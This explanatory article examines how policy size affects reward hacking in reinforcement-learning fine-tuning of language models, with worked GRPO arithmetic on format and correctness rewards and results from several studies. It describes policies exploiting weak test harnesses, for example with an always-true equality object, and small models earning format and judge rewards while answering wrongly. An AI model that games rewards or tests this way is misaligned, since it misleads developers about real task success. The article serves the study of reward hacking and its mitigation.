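# How model scale affects reward hacking and proxy exploitation in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

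## What are proxy rewards and reward hacking, and what does it mean to compare models by scale?

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a machine-learning system's training score without accomplishing the task behind the score. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They cannot grade millions of answers by hand, so they use a program or another model to do it. The resulting grade is only a proxy for what the developers want, and training sometimes raises it without making the model better at the intended task.

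Published experiments give conflicting results on whether larger models reward-hack more than smaller ones. Some of the conflict comes from differences in how the models behave, but some arises because "larger" and "hacks more" each have several meanings.

### The training loop

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. In each round of training, the policy writes several answers to each question in a batch, and a verifier, which is a program or model that checks the output, assigns each answer a reward. An update to the policy's parameters (its numerical weights) then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the updated policy starts the next batch. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce a well-known reasoning model, defines the training goal as maximising the expected reward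 over the training questions. This goal therefore excludes anything the reward doesn't capture.

How hard the update pushes on each answer depends on the algorithm. Many of the experiments on scale use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. GRPO scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. If the policy samples $G$ answers and they earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the "advantage" of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

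$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive advantage makes the answer more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 answers per question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87, because correct answers are reinforced more strongly when they are rarer.

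The formula does not account for how an answer earned its reward. If the one high-scoring answer used a trick, that trick is reinforced with an advantage of +3.87. A trick that never appears among the samples is not reinforced, which is one reason to expect size to matter, since models of different sizes start out writing different answers. When all 16 answers score the same, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of its answers were wrong. So once every sample for a question uses the same successful trick, training on that question no longer encourages or discourages the trick.

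Zhang and colleagues describe a variant of this group-scoring formula, Dr. GRPO, that removes the division by the standard deviation because dividing this way gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers score alike.

The standard GRPO objective also subtracts a penalty equal to a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. With a large $\beta$, an answer that the reference model would almost never write needs a much higher reward before the update favours it. In practice the penalty is often weak. Guo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited recent changes to the policy but not its total change from the starting point. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*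 (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, omits the penalty.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers pick a reward because it tracks their goal on the kind of behaviour they have in mind, which is roughly what the starting policy already does. Staying near that policy helps because the reward may no longer track the goal far from it. They prove that penalising distance from the starting policy gives a lower bound on improvement in the true objective, though their proof favours a different measure of distance from the commonly used KL divergence. However, in the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), true quality at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that other training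 settings might give a different result.

### What does the scoring

The proxy reward is the score that training uses. In the experiments on scale, it comes from a rule, a learned reward model, or a model acting as a judge.

Rule-based rewards require the fewest resources. Guo and colleagues required the policy to box its final answer to a mathematics problem, then compared that answer with the known solution. They ran submitted programs against a set of test cases. They also added a format reward for enclosing the reasoning in designated tags, weighted equally with the accuracy reward. The next section explains how a format reward can conflict with accuracy. Rules can also fail because of what they leave unchecked. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker that reads only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation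 and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and it learns to give any answer a numerical score. This lets them train on tasks for which nobody can write a scoring rule, such as giving helpful advice. However, the scores are unreliable for answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack them in large training runs. They did use them for general helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

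A model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the question, the answer and grading instructions, and returns a verdict. It needs no training on comparisons, but according to Wang and colleagues, its rewards inherit the judge's blind spots and language biases. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to check whether answers about charts were based on what the charts show. For a different set of image questions, the paper used keyword matching as a similar check, which a policy can pass by mentioning the right objects.

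Model size probably affects these kinds of reward hacking differently, because some require more knowledge than others. A model needs some knowledge of how test suites work to break one, but very little to pad an answer because a reward model favours length.

### Hacking and over-optimisation

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look selective and rise in the ratings. The rating is the proxy. The university's quality, which the rating is supposed to reflect, corresponds to the gold reward. The gold reward is a better measure of the goal, and researchers use it to evaluate the policy but not to train it. Rejecting good applicants is an exploit, a behaviour that raises the proxy reward but not the gold reward.

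"Gold" is a relative term. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained smaller models on its labels as proxies. Yao and colleagues used a judge with 235 billion parameters, which they say is not a perfect ground truth.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded language-model policies on programming problems for the fraction of tests they passed in an incomplete test harness, and kept a complete harness as the gold measure. The incomplete harness had known flaws that a policy could exploit, for instance by returning an object whose equality check is always true, so that it matched any expected output. Beigi and colleagues counted a submission as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the gold measure. The hack rate is the share of outputs that meet such a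 criterion.

Other definitions draw the line elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if there are any two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. They prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant. Practically every proxy is therefore hackable by this definition, but that doesn't tell us whether a given training run will lead a model to a policy with higher proxy reward and lower true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues call it hacking only if the proxy correlated with the true reward at the start and optimising it leaves the policy with a lower true reward than before training. If a policy learned to solve twice as many problems honestly and to cheat on a tenth of the rest, Beigi and colleagues would count that as hacking, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not.

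Over-optimisation means training against a proxy past the point where the gold reward peaks and begins to fall. It describes the course of training, whereas a hack is identified in an individual output. In the main run of Beigi and colleagues, with a 14-billion-parameter policy, the share of proxy tests passed rose to 0.86, while the gold score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Sustained hacking, which they dated from the first of two consecutive evaluations with a hack rate of at least 0.25, began only around step 164. The policy was therefore past its peak gold score for about sixty steps before it met the threshold for sustained hacking. During those steps, it produced a growing number of programs that passed the weak tests but only some of the full ones.

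### What "larger" can mean

Scale here means the policy's number of parameters unless another quantity is named. Studies do not always vary this separately from the size of the reward model or verifier, or from the length of training. Gao and colleagues separated policy size from reward model size. In one experiment they held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3 billion, and in another they fixed the reward model and compared two policies.

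By contrast, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a remedy on policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters and gives each policy a proxy reward model of its own size. The larger policies are also scored by a different gold model, since the gold model has to be stronger than the proxy. This design is sensible for testing a remedy, but it cannot isolate the effect of policy size, because a change in the results could come from the policy, the proxy or the gold model.

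Achievable performance also depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that it grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is how far, in KL divergence, the policy may move from its starting point. The smaller term sets the limit, so letting the policy move further doesn't help if the proxy was trained on too few comparisons.

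Training length is the easiest of these to overlook. If Beigi and colleagues had stopped at step 100, they would have reported a healthy model. Policies of different sizes may move different distances from their starting points and learn different amounts in the same number of steps, so comparing them at a fixed step can make a model that learns faster look more prone to reward hacking.

Even a clean comparison of parameter counts is only an indirect comparison of ability. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents for tasks such as traffic control and epidemic policy. They note that model capacity is one of several stand-ins for capability and that larger models are not always more capable, so they also varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the accuracy of their observations. Language models of the same size can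 also differ in ability. Guo and colleagues trained small models on material from their large one, and these outperformed the original instruction-tuned models of the same size.

Beigi and colleagues found a similar effect in a study more directly about reward hacking. They took base models (pretraining only) and instruction-tuned models (further trained to follow instructions) from three families, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and gave them all the same exploitable training. They then asked each model about wrong programs that the weak tests accept, and counted how often it recognised the error, predicted that the tests would accept the program, and explained the loophole. The share was 0.65 for the base version of Meta's Llama 3 and 0.82 for the instruction-tuned version, although both have 8 billion parameters.

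### Four ways to hack more

Suppose an experiment does hold everything fixed except the policy's size. "The larger model hacks more" could still report any of four results:

- a higher hack rate at the end of training;
- a wider gap between proxy and gold scores;
- an earlier onset, whether in training steps or in distance from the starting policy;
- a lower gold score.

Beigi and colleagues report the hack rate and when hacking begins. Gao and colleagues report the gap between proxy and gold scores, and the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks. Pan and colleagues plot the true reward against model size. These are different quantities, and they can give opposite results. In the following invented figures, each output either passes or fails each measure, and every output that passes the gold measure also passes the proxy.

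| | Small policy | Large policy | Which looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the proxy | 50% | 90% | |
| Passes the gold measure | 30% | 60% | Small |
| Hack rate (passes proxy, fails gold) | 20% | 30% | Large |
| Gap between proxy and gold | 20 points | 30 points | Large |
| Step at which hack rate reaches 10% | 60 | 120 | Small |

The large policy hacks more often but is also twice as good at the task. A developer worried about deception in any single output would prefer the small policy, while one who wants working programs would prefer the large one. Hacks also make up a smaller share of the large policy's proxy passes, a third compared with two fifths for the small policy. In this table, the gap between proxy and true scores equals the hack rate because every score is pass or fail. With graded scores, the two can differ, because a policy can have a large gap from many slightly overrated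 answers even if none crosses the threshold for a hack.

Such reversals occur in real experiments. Yao and colleagues trained image-reading models of several sizes with a reward that checks answers against a reference. Between 4 and 8 billion parameters, the hack rate fell from 16.6% to 14.5%, an improvement with scale. But the average gain in quality from reinforcement learning, on a ten-point scale, shrank from +0.48 to +0.01, and the share of answers that came out worse than before training rose from 35.3% to 41.7%. Each size is compared with its own starting model, so the larger one may have had less room to improve. Their hack rate is based on a judge model's verdict that an output is a hack, while Beigi and colleagues use a pair of numerical cut-offs, so only the direction of change within each study can be compared, not the rates themselves.

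## How can a reward for format work against a reward for correct answers?

A verifier, the program that marks mathematics answers, can't grade a page of working that doesn't show which number is the final answer. Developers therefore require a fixed layout, such as a boxed result, and many add a format reward for using it. This reward helps most early in training, when a base model writes little that the verifier can read. But a policy can also earn it without solving any problems, and sometimes it learns only the format.

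### Ways to pay for format

The simplest design adds format points to correctness points. For grade-school word problems, *wd1* (2025), a paper on training diffusion language models, gave 2 points for a correct answer, 0.125 for each correct tag, and 0.5 each for matching the overall pattern, using exact line breaks and answering with an integer. With four tags, a wrong integer in perfect format scores 2 points and a correct one scores 4. For Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) gave format much less weight, 0.1 against 0.9 for the answer.

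Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *COPO*, instead gave partial credit of 0.1 for a wrong answer that the verifier could extract, with 0 if it could extract no answer and 1 for a right answer.

Other designs penalise bad format. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount, less than 1, from any response that breaks the format, so a correct answer with a stray tag still earns a positive reward. A harsher design gives every badly formatted response −1, even if the answer is correct.

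A designer can also reward format only when the answer is right, which is called gating. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model that explains science and mathematics problems to students, multiplies an accuracy score by a format score, so a zero on either makes the reward zero. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that when correctness is 0 or 1, multiplying it by a second score is the same as giving that score only to correct answers.

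### What GRPO makes of the combined score

GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group, so the number of points matters less than how the answers rank and how far apart their scores are. For example, in groups of eight, a correct answer might earn 1 point and the right format 0.5.

Suppose a weak model gets all eight answers wrong and formats four of them. The rewards are four 0.5s and four 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The formatted answers get an advantage of +1 and the unformatted ones get −1. Now suppose a strong model formats all eight answers and gets four right. The rewards are four 1.5s and four 0.5s, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. The advantages are equally large in both groups, but they teach the weak model only format and the strong model only correctness.

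Lowering the format reward doesn't change the advantages in the weak model's group. If the reward is 0.01 instead of 0.5, the mean and the standard deviation both shrink to 0.005, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. The size of the format reward affects the advantages only in groups where format and correctness both vary.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss of information more generally. Its smallest example has a group of two answers and two pass-fail rewards. If one answer earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. The paper's alternative is to normalise each reward separately and then add the results. This would not help the weak model above, because its correctness scores are all zero and would still contribute nothing.

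Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, lets the weights matter again, but the correctness reward can then outweigh the format reward. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, scoring correctness from −3 to 3 and format as 0 or 1. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of the trained model's outputs were in the right format. Without the division, none were, although accuracy was nearly the same (29.3%, against 30.2% with ordinary GRPO).

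They also varied the weight directly, using a reward for keeping answers under 4,000 tokens. Brevity, like format, is much easier to achieve than correctness. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps while its correctness dropped. In a 7-billion-parameter model under GRPO, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to competition problems by less than half a percentage point. Only a cut to 0.25 made a clear difference. The cancellation of weights described above may explain part of this, but not all, because the weight also had little effect under separate normalisation, where it does not cancel.

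Format and correctness did not conflict in either group of eight. They do conflict when a group has one correct but unformatted answer and seven wrong but formatted ones. If the points for format and correctness are added, the correct answer earns 1 and the others earn 0.5 each, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If bad format instead scores −1 and a formatted wrong answer scores 0, the signs flip. The correct answer then gets −2.65, so GRPO makes the only correct answer in the group much less likely.

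The size is 2.65 either way because any single odd one out among eight gets plus or minus the square root of 7. All a design decides here is the sign, or whether there is any signal:

| Design | Reward for the correct, unformatted answer | Reward for each wrong, formatted answer | Advantage of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added points (1 for correct, 0.5 for format) | 1 | 0.5 | +2.65 |
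| Subtracted penalty (1 or −1 for the answer, less 0.5 for bad format) | 0.5 | −1 | +2.65 |
| Flat penalty (−1 for any bad format) | −1 | 0 | −2.65 |
| Partial credit (0, 0.1, 1), unformatted answers unreadable | 0 | 0.1 | −2.65 |
| Accuracy multiplied by format | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format bonus on correct answers only | 1 | 0 | +2.65 |

Normalising the two rewards separately doesn't solve this case either. With equal weights, the correct answer gets +2.65 for correctness and −2.65 for format, so the two cancel and the group provides no training signal.

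The +2.65 for added points assumes that the verifier can read an unformatted answer, which many can't. If a correct answer outside the box scores 0, added points behave like partial credit and push the correct answer down. A more lenient verifier may read the wrong number. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about failed training runs and their fixes, Verma (2026) warns against extracting the last number in a response, because it may come from an intermediate step. Verma prefers to score such a response as unreadable. This avoids rewarding a number that isn't the final answer, but it treats some right answers as failures.

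A format reward can also discourage a policy from trying anything difficult. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting particular frames. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon stopped requesting frames, because it could avoid the risk of a format error by guessing at random in the right layout. Suppose, for illustration, that correct format and a correct answer each earn 1 point, and any attempt with a format error scores zero. A guess among four options is always well formatted and earns 1.25 points on average. A policy that requests frames, keeps the format 70% of the time and is then right half the time earns only 1.05, even though its accuracy is 35% instead of 25%. Without the format reward, requesting frames scores higher. *FrameThinker* dropped the format reward and relied on the accuracy reward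 to enforce the format, since an invalid request ends the attempt and forfeits that reward.

### When a policy drifts to format alone

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, work out when a format reward takes over. They write the reward as $\alpha$ for a correct answer, $\beta$ for a wrong answer in the right format, and $\gamma$ for anything else, and they assume that every answer counted as correct is also well formatted. The update to the policy's reasoning then splits into a pull towards reasoning that leads to correct answers and a pull towards reasoning that leads to formatted ones. The weights on the two pulls are

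$$(\alpha - \beta)\cdot P(\text{correct}) \quad\text{and}\quad (\beta - \gamma)\cdot P(\text{format}),$$

where each $P$ is the policy's current probability of producing such an answer to the question. The policy tends to hack the reward on questions where it is seldom right and can easily comply.

If a response earns 0 for breaking the required format, 0.1 for following it with a wrong answer, and 1 for following it with a correct answer, the weight on correctness is 0.9 times the chance of being correct, and the weight on format is 0.1 times the chance of complying. Format gets the larger weight whenever the policy is less than one-ninth as likely to be correct as to comply. If the reward is instead 1 point for correctness and 0.5 for format, that threshold rises to one half.

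Only the differences between the three values matter, so making $\beta$ negative does not by itself remove the incentive to format wrong answers. With scores of 1, −0.5 and −1, a wrong answer still gets half a point more if it is formatted correctly. This incentive disappears only when $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, so that a wrong answer gets the same reward in any format.

Even a heavily weighted format reward has little effect when the policy already formats nearly all its answers correctly, because it reinforces the reasoning the policy already uses. The strong model in the worked example was in this situation. The danger is greatest when the policy can easily produce the required format but still does so inconsistently.

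The formula also leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which removes much of the protection that a small format weight seems to offer. When every sampled answer to a question is wrong, the division makes a format difference of 0.1 count as much as a difference of 1. For plain pass-fail rewards, Zhou and colleagues include the division and find that GRPO weights a question by $\sqrt{P/(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the policy's accuracy on it. The weight is 3 at 90% accuracy and 1/3 at 10%. A rare correct answer is reinforced more strongly when it is sampled, as the first section showed, but this happens so seldom that hard questions still get less weight overall.

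Their proposed correction divides the correctness part of the reward by the policy's current accuracy and the format part by its current compliance, which removes the bias towards whichever is easier. The policy still has to produce at least one correct answer among its samples, because otherwise there is no correctness reward to scale up.

### What this predicts about model size

A smaller model is usually right less often on the same problems, so by this analysis it should be more exposed to a format reward. Suppose a small and a large model both follow the format 90% of the time, and the reward is 0, 0.1 or 1. If the small model is right 2% of the time, its correctness weight is 0.018 and its format weight is 0.09, five times as large. If the large model is right 40% of the time, its correctness weight is 0.36, four times its format weight.

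The large model's higher success rate protects it from format hacking here, and its extra parameters matter only because they raise that rate. If the large model trained on problems that it solves 2% of the time, the two rewards would have exactly the same weights as they do for the small model. An experiment that trains both sizes on easy arithmetic could therefore find that format hacking disappears with scale, while the same experiment on olympiad problems could find it at both sizes.

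Large models do encounter problems like this. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics with a pass-fail reward, and about 70% of the steps had zero reward and no gradient because every answer in every group was wrong. That run had no separate format reward. If it had included one and the formatting had varied, the model could have learned only format in most steps.

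The prediction needs a lower limit, because a policy cannot drift towards a format that it can't produce. Han and colleagues gave their partial-credit reward to several small models. An instruction-tuned model with 0.5 billion parameters was formatting reliably within 40 steps, but then sampled no correct answers, got zero advantage on most questions and stopped improving. Base models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters still had an average reward below 0.1 after 300 steps, so they had not learned to earn the 0.1 for format consistently. Instruction tuning probably matters more than scale at this end of the range, since the 3-billion-parameter base model learned less of the format than an instruction-tuned model one-sixth its size.

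This argument applies to rewards that any competent model can earn with little effort, but not to exploits that take skill to find. A larger model could well be more prone to those exploits.

### Gating, and who pays for it

Verma describes format hacking as one of the most common complaints in community discussions of this kind of training. The format reward reaches 1.0 while accuracy stays at zero, and the developer asks whether the code has a bug. Verma says that the incentive is working as written, and that a wrong answer should score about the same whether or not it is well formatted, so that format counts only when the answer is right.

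The book's measured example is a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by querying a search tool. Its reward was a weighted sum of correctness (word overlap with the reference answer), a bonus for grounding the answer in retrieved text, and penalties for tool use, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. During training, the score held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run later collapsed into overlong output, and did so again after Verma doubled the length limit.

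Verma's fix was to multiply every reward except the one for correctness by a gate that rises smoothly with correctness. If $f$ is the correctness score from 0 to 1, the gate is $f$ times the logistic function of $f$, which is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at half marks and 0.73 at full marks. Verma reports that the hacking stopped, and that a version without the gate kept training but did worse. Verma chose a smooth gate because a sharp cut-off gives an almost-right answer no credit for good behaviour. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* supports that choice, reporting that with graded rewards, versions that switched on a length penalty at a threshold did worse than smooth multiplication.

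A gate works poorly for models that are seldom right. In the earlier example of a weak model with eight wrong answers, four of them formatted, all eight earn 0 under a gate. Every advantage is then 0, so the model learns nothing from the group, not even format. In a 3-billion-parameter model that Han and colleagues trained on correctness alone, 56% of questions produced groups like this. Verma ran 156 steps on a task beyond the base model's ability, and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000. Format points awarded regardless of correctness would at least have given such a model something to learn, and readable answers are useful if correct ones start to appear later.

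Gating one reward on another helps in some direct comparisons but not in others. When Liu and colleagues gave their length reward only for correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy under GRPO rose from 50.2% to 53.3% on AIME, a set of competition problems, but was flat or slightly lower on four other benchmarks. With separate normalisation, the same gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), where the second reward came from a model trained to recognise human-like solutions, multiplying the rewards and adding them gave similar results on bug fixing. On Countdown programs, hacks were easy to learn, and the policy still earned reward for them under addition even when the second model detected them. A gate seems to matter most when the policy can earn one reward while failing at the other.

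It also matters which reward controls the other. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reversed Verma's gate, so that bad format cancelled the reward for a correct answer, while a well-formatted wrong answer still earned its format points. Accuracy in mathematics was 71.4%, compared with 75.3% when the two rewards were added together and 72.3% with no format reward. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to slower learning, because a format error erases the correctness signal. But each figure comes from a single run, and Verma estimates that when scores vary by about 5 points between runs, confirming even a 3-point difference takes 44 runs of each version.

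For models that start out too weak for a gate, Verma recommends supervised fine-tuning on worked examples first, easier problems, or partial credit. Verma's later advice for agents that use tools also relaxes the rule about format by rewarding valid tool calls even when the task fails, because the software cannot execute a malformed call. The gate then applies only to extras such as efficiency. This brings back some of the risk that the gate removed, since an agent can earn points for well-formed calls that accomplish nothing.

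## Do small models learn the format without learning the answers?

Some small models do learn the format without learning the answers. In the most direct comparison by size, a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to follow one format in 99.5% of its outputs but gave no correct answers. Models with 1.5 billion parameters or more learned both the format and the answers from the same training. But the 0.5-billion-parameter model answered about a third of the questions correctly when its format had only one field, so size alone doesn't determine the outcome.

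When a small model learns the format but not the answers, the format reward may have left its accuracy lower than it would otherwise have been, which would be a trade-off between format and accuracy. The model may instead have failed to learn the answers for other reasons, and then removing the format reward would not improve accuracy. Distinguishing these cases requires runs that differ only in the format reward, and few studies include them.

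### One model family at four sizes

In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by combining facts from several documents. One question requires finding a television programme's creator, then that person's nationality, then the average income in that country. Each question came with a fixed set of documents, some irrelevant. The training method, CRAFT, used 312 steps of GRPO with eight sampled answers per question. All four models started from instruction-tuned checkpoints, although the results tables label them "Pre-Trained" or "Base".

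The full template has four tagged fields: a plan that splits the question into parts, a list of the documents to use, the reasoning, and the answer. Liu and colleagues also trained each model size on four shorter templates. One omits the plan, one omits the document list, one keeps only the reasoning and the answer, and one keeps only the answer.

Under the full template, an output could earn up to one point from each of four rewards:

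- format, for having every required tag in the right order;
- answer, for matching a reference answer exactly, apart from details such as capitals and punctuation;
- citation, with a full point for listing exactly the right documents and half a point for a partial match;
- faithfulness, for passing a 30-billion-parameter judge model's checks, such as whether the reasoning follows the plan and whether the documents support its claims.

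A badly formatted output received no reward for its answer or citations, but it could still receive the judge's points. Templates without a document list had no citation reward, and the answer-only template had only the format and answer rewards.

The rewards at the end of training on the full template were:

| Policy size | Format | Answer | Citation | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 2.40 |
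| 1.5B | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.84 |
| 3B | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 3.18 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.67 |

The answer reward rises almost twelvefold from the smallest model to the largest, while the format reward barely changes with size. The smallest model has the second-highest scores for both format and faithfulness, and those two rewards make up 77% of its total. Because that total is 60% of the available points, a developer who watched only the total might not suspect that the model's answers were nearly always wrong.

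The 7-billion-parameter run also used a lower learning rate and allowed outputs twice as long, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. But the three smaller models shared the same settings, and their answer rewards still rose from 0.07 to 0.62.

### What the smallest model learned

The smallest model had a format reward of 0.97, but it followed the full template only 25% of the time when Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on 2,000 examples from each of three benchmarks. At the other three sizes, the two measurements differ by no more than six percentage points. Liu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so the full-template results are weak evidence that a small model can learn a format without learning the answers.

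Two of the shorter templates give better evidence. The following figures for the 0.5-billion-parameter model are averages over the three benchmarks:

| Template | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, documents, reasoning, answer | 0.0% | 25.0% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Documents, reasoning, answer | 1.1% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Plan, reasoning, answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
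| Reasoning, answer | 1.0% | 99.5% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Answer only | 9.0% | 100.0% | 4.1% | 32.4% |

In the second and fourth rows, the model learned the format almost completely and lost the little accuracy it had. The previous section's analysis predicts roughly this for a model that is seldom right, because most of its training signal comes from format.

However, a score of exactly zero is odd. Liu and colleagues ran ten evaluations of 1,000 examples on each benchmark, and a model that guessed plausible names or dates should occasionally have been right. Its answers also shared some words with the reference answers. On the template without a plan, the average word-overlap score rose from 3.3 to 5.5 while exact matches fell to zero. Perhaps the model began to answer in a form that could never match exactly, such as a full sentence. Once all eight sampled answers had that form, the answer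 reward would be zero for the whole group and could not correct the habit.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the capacity for the more complex templates, but their own supervised fine-tuning results count against this as a full explanation. After supervised fine-tuning, a model of the same size using the reasoning-and-answer template got 11% of answers right on average across three benchmarks, and 22% on the one where it did best. The model could therefore sometimes produce reasoning and a correct answer in this template, but reinforcement learning led it to a policy that never did.

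The judge's reward may have contributed. With the two templates that the smallest model learned well, the judge rated 84% to 92% of the trained model's outputs as faithful, even though none had the right answer. An output can be consistent with its documents and still be wrong, but such a high rate suggests that the model had learned an easy way to get a high reward from the judge. Two human annotators agreed with the judge on 93% of its checks, but they examined only outputs from the 7-billion-parameter model. Nobody verified that the judge was equally reliable on outputs from a model that was always wrong.

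### The cost of a longer template at each size

Comparing the full template with the answer-only one gives a rough estimate of how much the extra fields reduce accuracy. The table shows average accuracy across the three benchmarks.

| Policy size | Before: full template | Before: answer only | After: full template | After: answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.7% | 4.1% | 0.6% | 32.4% |
| 1.5B | 7.0% | 23.9% | 38.9% | 43.8% |
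| 3B | 25.1% | 38.1% | 51.5% | 52.3% |
| 7B | 50.1% | 45.3% | 65.1% | 56.7% |

Before training, the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models were less accurate with the full template than with the short one. Training shrank the gap from 17 points to 5 at 1.5 billion parameters, and from 13 points to 1 at 3 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate with the full template from the start, and training widened the gap to 8 points, mostly because of one benchmark. The 0.5-billion-parameter model was the only one where training opened a large gap in favour of the short template.

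These results fit the idea that larger models can handle more formatting without losing accuracy. They don't show that the format reward caused the small model's failure, because every run had a format reward, including the successful answer-only run. Switching to the answer-only template also removes the judge and citation rewards and raises the answer's share of the available points from a quarter to half. It removes the written reasoning too, and at 7 billion parameters the average output shrinks from 145 tokens (words or word fragments) to 11.

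Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the judge's reward separately only at 7 billion parameters. Removing that reward lowered the share of correct answers by 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points, so it helped at that size. The same test on the smallest model would be more informative here, because that model earned the judge's reward without getting answers right.

### A model that learned the answers without the format

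Format compliance varied most erratically with model size under the template that had a plan but no document list. After training, it was 0% at 0.5 billion parameters, 96.3% at 1.5 billion, 15.6% at 3 billion and 98.5% at 7 billion.

Failure to sample the format before training doesn't explain these failures, although a model can't learn a format it never samples. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model followed this template 6.4% of the time. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so only 0.2% of the time but went on to learn it. In 6,000 test outputs, the untrained 0.5-billion-parameter model followed this template twice and never followed the full template, yet it went on to make more progress on the full template.

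The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 30% to 47% despite its poor formatting. If only 16% of its outputs followed the template, then at least about 31% must have been correct but badly formatted, and the evaluation evidently accepted them. This model therefore learned the answers without the format, while the smallest model did the reverse.

It is unclear how the model did this, because the training reward gave no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. The model may have followed the template more often during training than in the later test, or the two format checks may have differed. Liu and colleagues report repeated evaluations but no repeated training runs, so the failures at 0.5 and 3 billion parameters could also be due to chance in particular runs.

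### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning gives a model some practice at following layouts before reinforcement learning starts. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from the 0.5-billion-parameter runs in *COPO*, which gave base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model the same reward. Only the instruction-tuned version learned to format its answers reliably. Han and colleagues used difficult mathematics problems, and the only formatting they asked for was a last line beginning "Answer:".

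The average reward in the base-model runs stayed below 0.1. Since a formatted wrong answer earned 0.1 and a correct one earned 1, accuracy must have been below 10%, but the average doesn't show how often the models used the right layout. It would be 0.095, for example, if half the outputs were well formatted and a tenth of those were correct. The evidence on layout comes from Han and colleagues, who observed that the models failed to maintain it.

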